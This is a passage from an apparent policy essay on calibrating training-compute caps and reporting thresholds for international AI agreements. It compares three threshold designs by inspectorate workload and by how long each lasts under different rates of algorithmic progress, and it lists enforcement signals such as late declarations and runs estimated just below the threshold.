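The formula does not include the cap, but the level of the cap has a large effect on the workload. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for AI agreements. Three of these set two limits on training compute, and all three have a gap of 100. One is the MIRI draft, and the other two set limits of 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. One of those two is a later plan by Miotti, whose 2023 draft had a gap of 1,000. With the same assumptions about errors, progress and revisions, the formula gives all three proposals the same minimum gap. But MIRI's limits would produce roughly 295 reports a year, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have trained a total of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

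A lower cap is also harder to enforce, however wide the gap, because smaller clusters can reach it. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and needs no distinctive cooling equipment. It would take 117 days to reach MIRI's cap, but could take only 12 if progress of 10× a year led governments to lower the cap tenfold.

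The European margin gives an undercount allowance of 1.3, and 3 is reasonable if the counting rules are new or slightly unclear. The higher figure is safer at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to check how people use AI chips, finds that none of the existing regimes it examines has an independent technical way to verify the compute developers report. The parties could reduce the allowance once they have counted some of the same runs and compared their totals.

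The efficiency gain is the least certain of these inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range of 2× to 50×. With an undercount of 1.3×, that wider range requires a gap of 2.6× to 65× for one year, and about 5× to 3,250× for two. Frequent revisions therefore reduce the damage from a wrong guess.

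Epoch's author gives a central estimate of 10× a year. The author points out that at this rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and doubts that better algorithms alone could explain so large a difference. This is a reason not to project the figure many years ahead. A treaty should use the rate expected under its research restrictions. Until inspectors have measured that rate, I would use 10×, because guessing too high produces unnecessary reports, while guessing too low lets dangerous runs go unreported.

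The last step is to compare the workload with the staff available. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A treaty inspectorate of that size would have about 64,000 working hours a year. At the 333 hours per full review assumed earlier, the inspectorate could complete about 190 reviews a year.

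A cautious drafter might start with an undercount of 3, progress of 10× a year and revisions every two years. The formula gives a gap of 300, which would produce about 520 reports a year under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Reviewing them would take 97 people. With yearly revisions, the gap falls to 30, the reports to 150 and the staff to 28, which the inspectorate can manage. If clearer counting rules then reduce the undercount to 1.3, a gap of 13 is enough, and about 17 people could review the 90 or so reports.

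The drafter should also check the workload at the end of the interval. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year. If the number of training runs grew as quickly, 90 reports would become 225 within a year, and reviewing them would take 42 people. A treaty that restricted chip production would probably slow this growth, but some spare reviewing capacity would be sensible.

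Regulators can also reduce the workload by raising the reporting threshold, as the European Commission did. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the Commission's working paper with its final guidelines and shows that the Commission raised the lower threshold from a proposed 10^22 FLOP to 10^23. The upper threshold is 10^25, so the change narrowed the gap from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100. If the number of models triples with each tenfold drop in size, the change also removed about two-thirds of the models the rules would have covered. A treaty could raise its reporting threshold in the same way only if the smaller gap still met the minimum.

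### Three designs

All the designs below have a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes an undercount by a factor of 1.3 and three times as many runs for each tenfold drop in size. For the two-level design, the lifetimes are how long a run matching the original cap would still need a notification and how long it would still need approval.

| | Gap of 5, revised yearly | Gap of 100, full duties | Gap of 100, two levels |
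|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts at | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Approval starts at | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Reports in the first year | 40 | 295 | 295, of which 75 need approval |
| Hours of work | 14,000 | 98,000 | 25,400 |
| Lasts at 3× a year | 1.2 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years; 1.9 years |
| Lasts at 10× a year | 7 months | 1.9 years | 1.9 years; 11 months |
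| Lasts at 60× a year | 4 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years; 6 months |

With a gap of 5, about eight people could review every report, and most universities and open-source projects would have nothing to declare at first. Those universities and projects would probably prefer this design, as would governments that expect the research ban to work and trust themselves to revise the limits on time. The design fails if progress exceeds 3.8× a year, or if progress is 3× a year and a revision is more than about three months late.

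The reporting threshold also has to keep falling with the cap. If it falls 3× a year, it would be 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP after the third revision, below MIRI's starting threshold, and inspectors would receive about 200 reports a year. A narrow gap therefore postpones much of the burden on small developers, but avoids it altogether only if progress slows.

**A gap of 100 with full duties** is close to the MIRI draft. It would appeal to people who think a new method could make a small run dangerous, since inspectors would see the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. It would also suit two rival governments that don't trust each other's declarations. If they planned yearly revisions and progress was 10× a year, a revision could be more than ten months late before runs matching the original cap went unreported.

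This width would require about 55 full-time reviewers and place a heavy burden on small developers. MIRI compares the largest unmonitored cluster to one at a well-funded university lab, so some academic teams could train models large enough to need approval.

Even this gap needs regular revisions. Scher and colleagues schedule a review conference every three years, although their inspectorate could change the thresholds in between. If governments waited for the conference, the gap would have to be at least 35 with progress of 3× a year, and at least 1,300 with 10×. A gap of 100 would be wide enough only if progress stayed below about 4.3× a year.

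A gap of 100 could have two levels of duty. Developers would send a short notification for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and need approval for larger runs. About 14 people could handle the work. This would suit a government that wants protection against late revisions but has a small inspectorate. Small developers would probably accept it more readily than full duties, though they would prefer not to report at all.

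Its weakness is that the approval line is only a factor of ten below the cap. At 10× a year, after 11 months a run matching the original cap would need only a notification, so yearly revisions would be slightly too slow. The treaty could fix this by putting the approval line at 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 13 below the cap, but that would add about 15 full reviews a year.

To help catch forbidden training methods, inspectors could have ten days to demand a full review of any notified run, much as American officials did with computer exports. If they objected to one notice in nine, as those officials did, they would carry out 24 more reviews, and the total staff would rise to about 19.

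The MIRI draft could allow this design with little rewriting. Between the two thresholds, it already lets the inspectorate presume approval for some activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. A treaty could extend this to ordinary runs below 10^23 FLOP. MIRI also imagines the United States and China notifying each other of major training runs before they negotiate any limits, so part of the notification system might already exist by then.

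I think the two-level design is the best of the three while the rate of progress is so uncertain. It costs less than twice as much as the gap of 5 and still works if a revision is late, at least for notifications. If inspectors later found that progress had fallen to 1.5× a year, the case for the lower level would be much weaker, because a gap of 5 would then last more than three years.

### Signs that the gap is failing

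Inspectors might approve every run on the last permitted day without reading the reports or asking a question. A high approval rate is weak evidence of this, since most developers may be following the rules. A better test would be to plant a few reports with obvious errors, such as a planned FLOP total that the listed chips could not reach in the stated time, and see whether anyone notices. If nobody does, the treaty's parties should reduce the duties on smaller runs before they consider lowering the reporting threshold.

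**Efficient models appear below the reporting threshold.** Inspectors can look for these by testing openly released models that nobody had to declare. They need a fixed set of test scores that represents the capability the original cap allowed. With a gap of 100 and an undercount of 1.3, the gap is no longer wide enough once a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP reaches those scores.

A model that reaches them with 10^23 FLOP would be a useful earlier warning. If one appears within a year of the last revision, the most efficient developers are improving by at least 10× a year, and the next revision should come before its scheduled date. Inspectors would first have to check the developer's compute figure and confirm that the test questions had not leaked into the training data.

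A gap of 13× is enough for yearly revisions at a rate of 10× a year, but if a revision arrives six months late, the gap needs to be 41×. One delay may be bad luck, but after two, the drafters should calculate the gap from the actual time between revisions instead of the planned time. They can then widen the gap, or let an index lower the limits automatically when governments miss a deadline.

**Developers declare runs only after starting them.** Large developers have little excuse for declaring late, since they plan their compute in advance. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European duty to notify already extends to the planning phase. Inspectors should compare declared start dates with records of chip use. The MIRI draft requires governments to update their chip registers every 90 days, but 1,000 H100s can reach the cap in 12 days,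 so inspectors would need the data centres' own logs as well.

They should also look for runs planned just below the reporting threshold that later grow past it. A few will be honest changes of plan, but if there are many, developers are probably choosing their estimates to avoid advance review. Widening the gap would not solve this, because developers could keep their estimates just below the new threshold. Automatically pausing runs at the threshold would remove the advantage of a low estimate, provided the pause came before the model was dangerous. Barnett warns that once a model exists, a government may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.
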